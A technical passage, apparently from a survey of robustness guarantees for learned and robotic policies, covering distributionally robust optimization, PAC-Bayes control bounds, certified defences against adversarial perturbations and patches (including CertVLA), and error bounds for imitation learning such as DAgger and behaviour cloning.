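With sets like these, the hard problem of deciding how much shift to allow becomes one of choosing a radius. Too large a radius can make the policy useless as well as the guarantee. Suppose a robot may either attempt a grasp, with an average loss of 0.10 and $L=2$ as before, or leave the object alone, with a fixed loss of 0.30. At $r=0.05$ the expected loss of an attempt is at most 0.20, so the robot should try. At $r=0.15$ the limit is 0.40. If some distribution in the set reaches that limit, DRO selects the policy of never attempting a grasp, even though grasping works well in every kitchen tested.

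Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, try to avoid excess caution by including only realistic distributions in the set. They attribute much of this caution to the approximations used to solve Wasserstein problems, which let in many distributions unlike any real data. Their set contains the distributions that a generative model, such as a diffusion model, can produce while its reconstruction loss on the training data stays below a limit. Training alternates between adjusting the generator towards data that the predictor handles badly and training the predictor on what the generator produces.

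New inputs can enter this set because the limit on reconstruction loss controls the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the training distribution to the generated one. That divergence grows when the generator assigns low probability to the training data, but grows little when it adds new inputs. The limit alone would also admit unrealistic inputs. A radius of 0.1 in this direction admits any mixture in which 9.5% of the inputs are arbitrary, so the generator has to keep the inputs realistic.

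Wen and Yang tested the method on forecasting from electricity-grid records. They trained on 438 sequences from California in 2023 and 2024, and tested on 14 datasets from other years or from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. The average squared error was 0.0450 for ordinary training, 0.0342 for classical DRO with a Wasserstein distance, 0.0288 for classical DRO with a KL divergence, and 0.0163 for their method, a reduction of 64% from ordinary training. Adding diffusion-generated data without searching for a worst case reduced the error to 0.0271, lower than either classical DRO method. A good part of the gain may therefore come from more varied data.

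Their results also show that a model's error is only loosely related to the test data's distance from the training data. Queensland's 2021 data had the largest Wasserstein distance of any test set, 0.305, and the ordinary model's error on it was 0.0696. The 2023 data was closer, at 0.203, but the error was higher, at 0.0946. Even a developer who knew the right radius would not know which shifts of that size do harm.

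The theory for this method has a similar difficulty. If every possible target distribution lies within Wasserstein distance $\Gamma$ of one the generator can produce, the search underestimates the worst-case loss by at most an additional $L\,\Gamma$. But $\Gamma$ depends on places the developer has not seen, so someone still has to judge whether a generator trained on data from California can produce data resembling Queensland's.

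A separate problem is that a developer has only $n$ training examples, not the distribution they came from. Birrell and Shen show that the resulting error can be small. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a fixed radius, they compare the best worst-case loss computed from the sample with the best one for the true training distribution. The probability that the sample value exceeds the true value by more than $2D_n+\epsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$, and the same bound holds in the other direction. The term $D_n$ depends on how flexible the model class is and, under suitable assumptions, shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. For $n=10{,}000$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, the bound on the probability is about 0.03%.

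For classification, they prove a similar result for sets that combine both kinds of change, so the adversary can make night pictures more common and also darken each one. With these theorems, a developer can tell that a sample is good enough to train for a chosen set, but must still choose the set's radius.

Sometimes the training data cannot determine how badly a model would do on the chosen set of distributions. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) study this case for linear models in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*. In their real-data test, the task is to predict the activity of one gene from that of three others. The training data contain ordinary cells and cells in which experimenters knocked out one of the three, which shows whether that gene affects the target. Each of the other two may be correlated with the target only because something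 unobserved affects both, and more data of the same kind would not show whether this is so.

Suppose a model gives weight $b$ to a gene that nobody has knocked out, and we know only that the true effect $b^\star$ lies between $-C$ and $C$. A shift that moves this gene's activity by $s$ adds $s^2(b^\star-b)^2$ to the squared error. In the worst case this is $s^2(C+|b|)^2$, which is smallest at $b=0$. For $C=0.5$ and $s=2$, the worst-case added error is 1 for a model that ignores the gene and 4 for a model with $b=0.5$.

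Kostin and colleagues prove the general version. The lowest worst-case error any algorithm can achieve grows in proportion to the squared size of the shift in directions that the training environments did not cover. If that shift is large, the best model ignores those directions. If it is small, using them still reduces error because the correlation helps on ordinary cells. The result requires a known limit $C$, without which the worst case is infinite.

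On the gene data, two existing robust methods did best when the test cells had the same knockout as the training cells. As the share of cells with other knockouts grew, these methods fell further short of what was achievable, and the method that allows for the missing information generalised better. This is encouraging because real cells need not follow a linear model. The result is also more useful in practice than a radius, because it shows what to vary in training. Protecting a policy against changes in counter height requires training it at different heights, since the mathematics can't replace data that were never collected.

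### Worst groups in language-model training

*Generalization Bounds on Optimal Control for Transformer Training and Wasserstein Distributional Robustness* (Akman, Saldi and Yüksel, 2026) applies the theory of distributionally robust optimization (DRO) to Transformers, the network architecture behind most language models. It treats the layers as time steps and the weights as control actions, and proves that some choice of weights is optimal against the worst data distribution in a Wasserstein ball. The analysis uses dynamic programming instead of gradient descent, so it does not describe how people train large models today.

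Group DRO is easier to apply at scale because it only needs a weight for each group. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train language models on about 14,000 mathematics problems. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The standard method, GRPO, gives every problem the same weight and number of attempts.

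Panaganti and colleagues group problems by how often the model has recently solved them, and regroup them as it improves. One variant, Prompt-GDRO, gives group $b$ a weight proportional to $e^{\eta S_b}$, where $S_b$ is a running average of the group's loss and $\eta$ sets how strongly the weighting favours the hardest groups. In the idealised version, with exact losses and $B$ fixed groups, this amounts to minimising a smooth function that exceeds the worst group's loss by at most $(\ln B)/\eta$. The other variant, Rollout-GDRO, shifts attempts from problems the model already solves to those with uncertain outcomes, without changing the weights or the average number of attempts.

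The table gives the percentage of benchmark problems for which at least one of eight answers was correct.

| Model | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 50.74 | 55.68 | 56.14 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 56.31 | 63.70 | 62.27 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 62.04 | 67.60 | 67.75 |

The gains are between 5 and 7.5 percentage points, which Panaganti and colleagues report as relative gains of 9% to 13%. They took each number from the best checkpoint of its run. In a smaller study on the MATH benchmark, they directly measured the worst group's success rate on a single attempt. It was 33.9% under GRPO, 37.7% under a simpler form of group DRO, and 39.6% under Prompt-GDRO.

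These improvements are useful, but little of the theoretical guarantee still applies. The convergence theory that Panaganti and colleagues cite assumes a convex problem, and training a neural network is not convex, so they present the theory as a guiding principle for this setting. The ambiguity set is also modest, since it contains only mixtures of the training problems, grouped by how difficult the model finds them. The most relevant evidence about shifts outside that set comes from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Prompt-GDRO raised average accuracy by 2.9, 5.3 and 1.6 points for the three model sizes. Training harder on difficult mathematics seems to have helped a little outside mathematics, though the theory does not guarantee this.

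### One environment, one sample

A robot that has practised in 1,000 rooms may have recorded millions of images, but consecutive images from the same room are not independent. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) counts each room as a single sample. An environment here is everything outside the robot that affects a run, such as the obstacle layout or the object to grasp. The policy runs once in each environment, and the whole rollout receives one cost between 0 and 1. Ordinary learning theory then applies, with environments in place of inputs and rollouts in place of labels.

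The method learns a probability distribution $P$ over policies and draws a policy from it for each run. Before seeing any environment, the developer fixes another distribution over policies, the prior $P_0$. It need not be correct in any sense, but a poor one makes the bound weaker. If the $N$ training environments are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

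$$\text{expected cost}\;\le\;\text{training cost}+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

The KL term measures how far training moved the policy from the prior, and so limits how closely the policy can have fitted the particular rooms it was trained in. For $N=1000$, a KL divergence of 10 and $\delta=0.01$, the square root is about 0.097. A training cost of 5% then guarantees an expected cost of at most 14.7% in new environments.

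Because the cost is measured by running the policy, it includes the effects of the policy's own mistakes, so the guarantee needs no separate term for compounding error. However, the developer must be able to run any candidate policy in every training environment, in a simulator or on the real robot, so recordings of an expert are not enough.

Majumdar and colleagues first simulated a wheeled robot driving among 20 to 40 cylinders. The robot steered using 20 distance readings, and any collision had a cost of 1. In the simplest version, the policy was one of 50 steering rules, so with a uniform prior the KL divergence could not exceed $\ln 50$, or about 3.9. In another version, training could adjust ten steering parameters freely. The table compares the certified success rates with the success rates in 100,000 further environments. The certified rates hold with 99% confidence and come from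 a slightly tighter form of the bound.

| Policy | Training environments | Certified success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steering rules | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 50 steering rules | 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 50 steering rules | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| Ten free parameters | 100 | 77.6% | 92.5% |

Adding environments hardly improved the robot's performance, but it brought the certified rate much closer to the true rate. The more flexible policy performed slightly better in practice but had a worse certificate.

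The grasping policy, a neural network that chose where to grip from a depth image, had a certified success rate of 70.6% after training on 2,000 simulated objects. The drone policy, trained in 1,000 simulated environments, had a certified rate of 88.6%, and on a real drone it avoided the obstacles in 18 of 20 trials. Twenty trials are too few to test the certificate, since a policy with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in at least 18 of them about 9% of the time. The certificate also covers only new simulated environments, and flying in a real room is a shift from those.

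The basic bound assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the training environments. To relax this, Majumdar and colleagues allow any new distribution whose KL divergence from the old one is at most $\mathcal B$, and compute the highest cost possible within that limit. They tested this with obstacles whose average radius was 0.11 metres greater than in training, which gave $\mathcal B=0.0819$. A shift of that size can raise a failure rate from 7% to about 19%. After training in 5,000 environments, the robot's certified success rate under the shift was 80.3%, and its measured rate was about 91.8%.

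In that experiment $\mathcal B$ was known exactly, because the experimenters had specified both distributions. For real kitchens, someone would have to guess it. Because the set is defined by an f-divergence, it excludes environments that could not have occurred in training. The obstacle radii lay between 0.10 and 1.10 metres both before and after the shift, so the guarantee would not cover obstacles of radius 1.5 metres.

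Tight guarantees are harder to get for large policies, because training can move millions of parameters away from the prior. If the KL divergence reached one million, reducing the margin to 10 percentage points would take about 50 million environments. The household robot $\pi_{0.5}$ had training data from mobile robots in about 100 homes. With $N=100$ and $\delta=0.01$, the margin in the formula above is 19.5 points even if the KL divergence is zero. The KL divergence was easier to keep small for the grasping network, because it took its visual features from a pretrained network and learned only three further layers.

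Certifying a large policy takes fewer environments if some are held out for testing. By the formula for independent test examples, testing a finished policy of any size in 1,000 new environments from the same distribution would give its expected cost to within 5.1 points at the same confidence. The PAC-Bayes bound is more useful when the policy is small and environments are scarce, because the same environments can be used to train the policy and certify it.

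## Certificates against bounded changes to the input

The bounds in the last section concern averages, so a policy can satisfy them and still fail on a particular image. A certificate for a single input is a proof that a given model's answer stays the same, or within some limit, under every change to that input in a stated set, such as all changes below a certain size.

Researchers often measure robustness by attacking a model and recording its accuracy on the attacked test inputs. The result depends on the attack. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that other attacks may succeed where one fails, and that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. A certificate rules out every attack within a specified set of input changes, including attacks nobody has invented yet. A model's certified accuracy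 is the share of test inputs on which it is both correct and certified, so no attack within the set can push its test accuracy below that share. Its accuracy under the worst attack may be higher, because most methods sometimes fail to certify an input that is in fact safe.

### Randomised smoothing

Large networks are hard to analyse directly, and by 2019 exact methods had handled only networks with up to about 100,000 activations. Randomised smoothing avoids this analysis by treating the network as a black box. Earlier papers introduced the method with weaker guarantees, and Cohen and colleagues then proved the largest radius of input change it can certify.

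To classify an image $x$, a computer makes many copies of it, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of each copy, runs the network on all of them, and returns the most common answer. This procedure is itself a classifier, called the smoothed classifier. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the network gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every image whose distance from $x$ is less than

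$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr).$$

Distance here is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transform from the section on accuracy. For $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ is −1.28, so $R=0.25\times2.56\approx0.64$.

The proof is easiest with two classes. If an adversary changes the image by $\delta$, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by $\delta$ as well, but it still overlaps heavily with the old cloud when $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$. All we know about the network is that it answers A on 90% of the old cloud. The worst network consistent with this places its other answers where the new cloud is densest relative to the old one, which is the region beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. On the new cloud, that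 network answers A with probability

$$\Phi\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Bigr).$$

For this network, A's probability is about 75% after a change of size 0.3 and falls to 50% at 0.64, where A loses its majority. Every other network with the same $p_A$ gives A at least as high a probability, so the theorem needs no assumption about the network. Because this network reaches 50% at 0.64, nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

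In practice, $p_A$ has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 more to compute a lower confidence limit on its probability. If the limit was not above one half, the procedure issued no certificate. Each certificate it issued had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds for a prediction from 100 copies without a certificate.

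More noise allows a larger certified radius but hides more of the picture. With $\sigma=0.25$, the smoothed ImageNet classifier was 67% accurate and had 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. With $\sigma=1$, it was 44% accurate and had 12% certified accuracy at radius 3. The underlying network has to classify noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on them. Later work described in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) puts a denoiser, typically a diffusion model, in front of a pretrained classifier, so the classifier needs no retraining.

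*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids sampling, so its certificates have no error probability. If a two-class network's score $f(x)$ has Lipschitz constant at most $K$, its sign cannot change within a distance of $|f(x)|/K$ from $x$. $K$ is usually calculated as the product of the layers' constants, which quickly becomes too large to be useful. For twenty layers with a constant of 2, it is over a million. LipNeXt keeps the constant of every layer at 1 or below, and Hu and colleagues scaled it to between one and two billion parameters. However, it leaves out attention, which Transformers use to combine information from different parts of their input, because the Lipschitz constant of attention is hard to control. Most language models and VLAs rely on attention, so the method does not directly apply to them.

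### From one prediction to a whole run

A robot's actions are usually continuous, so noisy copies of a picture rarely produce exactly the same action twice, and no action gets a majority. *TrajRS* (2026), which is about predicting pedestrians' paths, converts the output to a yes or no according to whether the predicted path stays within a safe distance of the true one. The smoothing formula then applies to the probability of a yes. This check requires the true path, so it works on recorded data but not while a car is driving, when the pedestrian's future path is still unknown.

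Averaging the noisy outputs instead can produce an action that no sensible policy would choose. If half the noisy copies send a drone to the left of a pillar and half to the right, the average sends it into the pillar. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by grouping similar outputs into clusters, discarding outliers, averaging within each cluster, and picking one of these averages at random, with probability proportional to cluster size. The certificate gives a set of small regions, one per cluster, and a lower bound on the probability that the output falls in one of them for any input within the radius. In a quadrotor control task, the method had 90% fewer collisions than the best earlier form of smoothing.

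A certificate for a smoothed policy applies only if the robot runs the smoothed policy. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), smoothing with $\sigma=0.10$ lowered the success rate without attacks to about 65% for every policy tested. The researchers therefore deployed the unsmoothed policy, which the certificates do not cover.

Valid certificates for single frames do not certify a whole run. A certified action may still differ slightly from the original one, so errors can compound and lead the robot to images that have not been certified. Whether these differences shrink or grow depends on the stability of the controlled system. The certificates themselves can also be wrong, and if each has a 0.1% chance of error, the upper bound on the chance of at least one error in 1,000 decisions reaches 100%, which guarantees nothing about the run. Lowering the permitted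 error per certificate would solve this, and Cohen and colleagues found that doing so reduces certified accuracy only slightly. Computing time is a bigger obstacle. At 110 seconds per certificate, a two-minute task with one decision per second would take more than three and a half hours to certify.

### A certificate for runs with a patch in view

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) certifies whole runs of a VLA against a different kind of change, such as a printed sticker on the table. In each camera image, an adversary may replace one connected region with arbitrary content. The region must fit in a square of $P\times P$ pixels, but it can be anywhere in the image and can move between decisions.

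The defence uses a fixed set of masks, each blanking out one square of the picture. If the masks are $M$ pixels wide and start $s$ pixels apart, any patch of width $P\le M-s+1$ fits entirely inside at least one mask. For example, masks 75 pixels wide that start 38 pixels apart cover every patch up to 38 pixels wide.

The patch's location is unknown, so the algorithm checks masks in pairs. It applies a mask $i$ and computes the action $A_i$. It then adds each second mask $j$ in turn and computes $A_{ij}$. If $A_i$ is close to $A_{ij}$ for every $j$, the robot executes $A_i$ and the decision is certified. Otherwise the algorithm tries another first mask. One of the second masks must cover the patch, and with that mask in place the policy receives the same input as it would without the patch. The executed action is therefore close to one that the patch could not have influenced. Unlike the guarantee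 from smoothing, this one has no error probability.

The threshold for counting two actions as close depends on the pair of masks, because hiding the gripper changes the action more than hiding a corner of the wall. Lu and colleagues scale the difference in each coordinate of the action by that coordinate's valid range, then average over all coordinates. For each pair, they use unattacked runs to compute a value $Q_{ij}$ such that 95% of the pair's differences fall below it. A pair passes if its difference is at most $\tau Q_{ij}$ plus a negligible constant.

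To choose $\tau$, they take further unattacked runs and find, for each run, the smallest threshold at which every decision would have passed. From these values they set $\tau$ high enough that a new unattacked run of the same kind passes with probability at least $1-\alpha$. In the main experiments $\alpha$ was 0.5, so the guaranteed probability of certifying such a run was only one half. A smaller $\alpha$ would certify more runs but permit larger deviations. For any $\alpha$, $\tau$ reflects how much the policy's actions normally vary under masking, which may be more than the task can tolerate.

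A whole run is certified if every decision in it passes. The algorithm checks the pictures that the robot receives, so the argument still holds when earlier actions have changed the view. However, a run can be certified only after it ends. If no first mask passes at some step, the robot executes an uncertified action and the run is not certified.

The certificate also compares each action with a patch-free prediction at the state the robot has reached, which may differ from the state it would have reached without the patch. Suppose the patch shifts each movement a millimetre to the left, which is within the tolerance. After 50 decisions the arm could be five centimetres off, unless the policy corrects for the drift, and every decision would still be certified. For a certificate to imply success, Lu and colleagues therefore also require that every run whose actions are all consistent with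 patch-free predictions completes the task. A finite number of trials cannot establish this condition, because it covers every such run, including those nobody has tried.

The experiments tested four VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, with patches and with altered object textures. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded with the defence, and the percentage that both succeeded and received a certificate.

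| Policy | Patch: success | Patch: certified success | Texture: success | Texture: certified success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned for masked pictures | 94.0 | 82.5 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
| $\pi_0$ | 83.5 | 61.8 | 84.0 | 62.5 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 90.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 | 88.5 |

These rates are high for whole runs, but they are not comparable to certified accuracy for images because they were measured under particular attacks. Another patch could make more decisions fail the check, so 94% is not a lower limit for all patches. The rates also leave out certified runs that failed, which would be the most direct evidence against the extra condition.

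On a real robot arm, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 9 of 10 pick-and-place trials without a patch, 4 of 10 with a patch, and 6 of 10 with the patch and the defence. Three of those six successful runs were certified. With so few trials, an improvement from 4 to 6 could easily be due to chance.

The defence also requires much more computation than the undefended policy. With 64 masks, it makes between 66 and 4,161 model calls per decision instead of one. Smaller masks hide less of the scene and raised both success and certification, but it takes more of them to cover the same patch, and the maximum number of calls grows with the square of the number of masks.

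### Changes described in words

The main objection to certificates is that few real shifts are confined to a small pixel distance or a single patch. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values. Changing each by 2% of the full range, as in the earlier road-sign example, moves the picture a distance of about 7.8. The radius of 0.64 from the worked example allows a uniform change of less than half a brightness step out of 255. The change caused by dusk is far outside that radius, and no mask can remove it because it affects every pixel.

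Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, respond to this by describing the permitted change in words. They use CLIP models, which turn pictures and captions into vectors of length 1, called embeddings, in a shared space. The model labels a picture with the caption whose embedding is most similar. Two captions that differ in one attribute, such as a photo of gyoza (a kind of dumpling) and a photo of triangular gyoza, define a plane in this space. The method rotates the part of the picture's embedding that lies in the plane towards the new attribute, and leaves the rest unchanged. At angle $\varphi$, one label's lead over another is

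$$m(\varphi)=A\cos\varphi+B\sin\varphi+C,$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ follow from the embeddings. Solving $m(\varphi)=0$ for each pair of labels gives every angle at which the answer can change. For one picture of gyoza, the answer stayed the same for 77% of the way to "triangular" and then became samosa.

These intervals are exact for the path through the embedding space, but a photograph of a triangular dumpling may not lie on that path. To test the match, Yang and colleagues fitted other paths to sequences of pictures and compared how much of each path left the answer unchanged. For generated colour changes in pet photographs, the average discrepancy was 6.9 percentage points, against 12.6 for a method that blends two pictures. For real aircraft photographs from different viewpoints, it was 26.8 points, against 31.9. The real sequences are only a partly independent check, because the researchers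 ordered the pictures using the vision-language model itself.

A user can allow for a mismatch by choosing a margin $\delta$, much as one chooses the radius of an ambiguity set. The answer is then certain for every embedding within $\delta$ of the path, provided that its lead over each other label exceeds $\delta$ times the distance between the two labels' embeddings. Yang and colleagues did not estimate how large $\delta$ is for real pictures. A change described in words is much closer than a small pixel change to what happens in a new kitchen, but the link between the proof and actual pictures then has to be measured, and for viewpoint changes the measured link is still weak.

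Robots need guarantees about more than stable labels. In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (April 2026), Li, Yin and colleagues found that existing defences for VLAs were mostly empirical. They say certificates would have to handle simultaneous changes to the pictures, the instruction and the robot's sense of its own position; small errors that compound over a whole trajectory; and the time limits of real-time control. CertVLA, from August, addresses whole trajectories, but it covers only bounded changes to the pictures and requires many model calls. Swapped objects and altered lighting, which the survey also lists as realistic threats, can easily exceed any patch size that CertVLA certifies. Li and colleagues expect progress to require limits on the error at each step combined with stability over the whole trajectory, since a small error in each action is harmless only if the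 later motion does not amplify it.

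## Shift caused by the policy itself: imitation with discrete actions

A single wrong choice can start compounding error. Suppose a warehouse robot chooses to go left, right or straight on at each junction, and it learned from recordings of a person who always took the correct route. One wrong turn takes it into an aisle in none of the recordings. There it may make another wrong turn and never get back to the route.

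In this section, actions come from a finite list, so at each step the clone picks either the expert's action or a different one. The expert is deterministic except where noted.

### How one mistake can cost a whole run

The robot earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each of $H$ steps, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total under a policy $\pi$. The clone's on-expert error $\varepsilon$ is its average probability of choosing a different action from the expert in the states of the expert's own runs. Its execution error is the same quantity in the states the clone reaches when it runs by itself. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much less reward the clone earns than the expert, using only the on-expert error, and the bound grows with the square of the horizon $H$.

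To derive it, start the clone and the expert in the same state and expose them to the same chance events. They visit the same states until they first choose differently. The chance that this happens at some point in the run is at most $H\varepsilon$, and it can cost at most the whole reward of $H$. Therefore

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;H\cdot H\varepsilon=H^2\varepsilon.$$

For $H=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the clone departs from the expert's route in at most 10% of runs and loses at most 10 of the 100 available units of reward on average. A clone that errs with probability 0.001 at every step and earns nothing from its first error onwards loses 4.9 on average, about half the bound. If each error forfeited only one step's reward and did not make later errors more likely, the average loss would be $H\varepsilon=0.1$.

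Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a condition for this slower growth. Let $u$ be the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If $u$ is small, the task is recoverable. A wrong aisle might cost the robot a few steps, but driving off the loading dock costs it the rest of the run. They prove that

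$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;u\,H\,\varepsilon_{\text{run}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{run}}$ is the execution error. For the proof, let the clone control the first $t$ steps and the expert the rest. Giving the clone one more step costs at most $u$ times the probability that it errs at that step, and adding this up over all $H$ steps gives the bound. With $H=100$ and an execution error of 0.001, the bound is 0.1 for $u=1$ and 10 for $u=100$.

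A small $u$ doesn't help a cloned policy much if its execution error is high, and the expert's recordings only let us measure the clone's on-expert error. In a state the expert never visited, the clone may choose the wrong action every time, even if the right one would solve the problem immediately.

### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's own states

This happened when Ross and colleagues cloned a planning program that was an expert at Super Mario Bros. The clone used features of the screen to decide which of four buttons to press, and it often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings never showed what to do right beside one, and further recordings didn't improve the clone.

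Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples as follows:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

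In step 2, the expert can also take some of the actions, less often each round. This keeps poor early policies from filling the data with states that a better policy would not reach. In Mario, where a stage is about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, DAgger's policies travelled an average of 3,030 units with this help and 2,980 without it. In a racing game on a track without barriers, the cloned driver kept falling off no matter how many laps it learned from, because the expert's laps were all very similar. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the driver no longer fell off.

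DAgger guarantees that, after on the order of $uH$ rounds (ignoring logarithmic factors), at least one of the policies loses at most $uH\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant. Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the average error of the best single policy in the class on the states gathered over all $N$ rounds. If no policy in the class can match the expert on those states, $\varepsilon_N$ stays large, and so does the bound. The expert must also label states it would never have entered, which is a serious demand on a human expert.

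The training method must also be no-regret, meaning that its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy. Retraining on all the data has this property for strongly convex losses, but the loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights. The guarantee also assumes unlimited runs in every round. With a few runs per round, the proof requires on the order of $u^2H^2$ rounds, or about 10,000 for $u=1$ and $H=100$. The experiments used 20 rounds, so far fewer are probably enough in practice than the proof requires.

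### A lower bound for every learner

The quadratic bound applies to any policy with a given on-expert error, but a good learner might avoid the worst of them. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that behaviour cloning learns Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example perfectly from a single demonstration. They therefore asked how well any learner could do with a given number of demonstrations.

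Their setting has a finite set $S$ of states, and the expert may act differently in the same state at different steps. They prove that for any learner with $n$ demonstrations there is a problem on which its expected loss of reward is at least of order

$$\frac{|S|\,H^2}{n}.$$

For 10 states and 100 steps, the lower bound is of order $100{,}000/n$, so reducing the loss to 1 takes on the order of 100,000 demonstrations. Some states will be missing from the demonstrations, and there the learner has to guess because it doesn't know the expert's action or where any action leads. Rajaraman and colleagues construct the problem so that wrong guesses compound. Behaviour cloning matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, because its on-expert error is of order $|S|/n$ and the quadratic bound multiplies this error by $H^2$.

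The lower bound holds even if the learner can query the expert during its $n$ runs, so DAgger can't improve on behaviour cloning in the worst case. This is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, because $u$ can be as large as $H$ when mistakes are not recoverable.

It does help to know how the environment responds to each action, for example from an accurate simulator. Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm for this case. It copies the expert wherever the demonstrations show what the expert did, and elsewhere it chooses actions so that the distribution of visited states resembles the expert's. Its loss is at most of order $|S|H^{3/2}/n$, which for $H=100$ is smaller by a factor of 10 than the bound without this knowledge.

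### Logarithmic loss and a bound without the horizon

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that a very common form of behaviour cloning often avoids quadratic growth. This form minimises the logarithmic loss, the sum of $-\ln\pi(a\mid x)$ over all recorded pairs of state $x$ and action $a$. The probability of a run is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the next states. The environment's probabilities are the same for every policy, so minimising the logarithmic loss selects the policy under which the recorded runs are most probable.

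Suppose the policy comes from a finite class $\Pi$ that contains the expert. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_H^2=\sum_\tau\Bigl(\sqrt{P_{\hat\pi}(\tau)}-\sqrt{P_{\pi^\star}(\tau)}\Bigr)^2\;\le\;\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\tau$ ranges over all possible runs. The left side is the squared Hellinger distance between the clone's runs and the expert's, and it lies between 0 and 2. For a million policies, $\delta=0.01$ and $n=1000$, the bound is $2\times18.4/1000\approx0.037$. The horizon does not appear in it, so the result is the same for runs of 10 steps and runs of 10,000.

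If the clone is also deterministic, $D_H^2$ is exactly twice the probability that clone and expert disagree at least once in a run. A value of 0.037 means that at least 98.2% of runs contain no disagreement. The general theorem also covers clones that choose actions at random, and it limits the lost reward to $4R\,D_H^2$, where $R$ is the largest possible total reward. If the reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, the clone's success rate is at most 14.7 percentage points below the expert's.

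$H$ drops out because each run counts as a single sample, however long it is, as in the work of Majumdar and colleagues. If a deterministic policy disagrees with the expert somewhere in more than 1.84% of runs, the chance that it matches all 1,000 demonstrations is less than $e^{-18.4}$, or about one in 100 million. Even with a million such policies in the class, the chance that any of them matches every demonstration is at most about 1%.

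The probability of a disagreement is the same whether the clone or the expert is in control, because they visit the same states until they first disagree. The classical proof also used this fact, but it estimated the probability by adding up the errors of $H$ separate steps.

### Where the horizon comes back

The new bound is consistent with the lower bound because both $|\Pi|$ and $R$ may depend on $H$. Suppose the learner has $K$ candidate rules for choosing an action. There are $K$ policies if it must use the same rule at every step, and $K^H$ if it can choose a separate rule for each step, so $\ln|\Pi|=H\ln K$ in the second case. The table shows how the guaranteed limit on lost reward grows in each case, omitting constants and $\delta$.

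| Reward | Same rule at every step | Separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 for the whole run | $\ln K/n$ | $H\ln K/n$ |
| Up to 1 at every step | $H\ln K/n$ | $H^2\ln K/n$ |

The bottom right cell is the setting of Rajaraman and colleagues, where the square is unavoidable. With a million rules and a separate choice at each of 100 steps, the bound on $D_H^2$ rises from 0.037 to 2.77, which is uninformative because $D_H^2$ can never exceed 2. Bringing the bound back to 0.037 would take about 75,000 demonstrations. Most practical systems use one network with the same weights at every step, so the left column describes them better.

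Foster and colleagues prove that with a reward at every step, a loss of order $H/n$ is sometimes unavoidable, even if there are only two candidate policies, the task is fully recoverable and the learner can query the expert. Without further assumptions, querying the expert, as DAgger does, therefore can't improve the dependence on $H$ when the policy uses the same rule at every step. It can still help when each step has its own rule, or when the expert's ordinary behaviour is complicated but correcting a mistake is simple.

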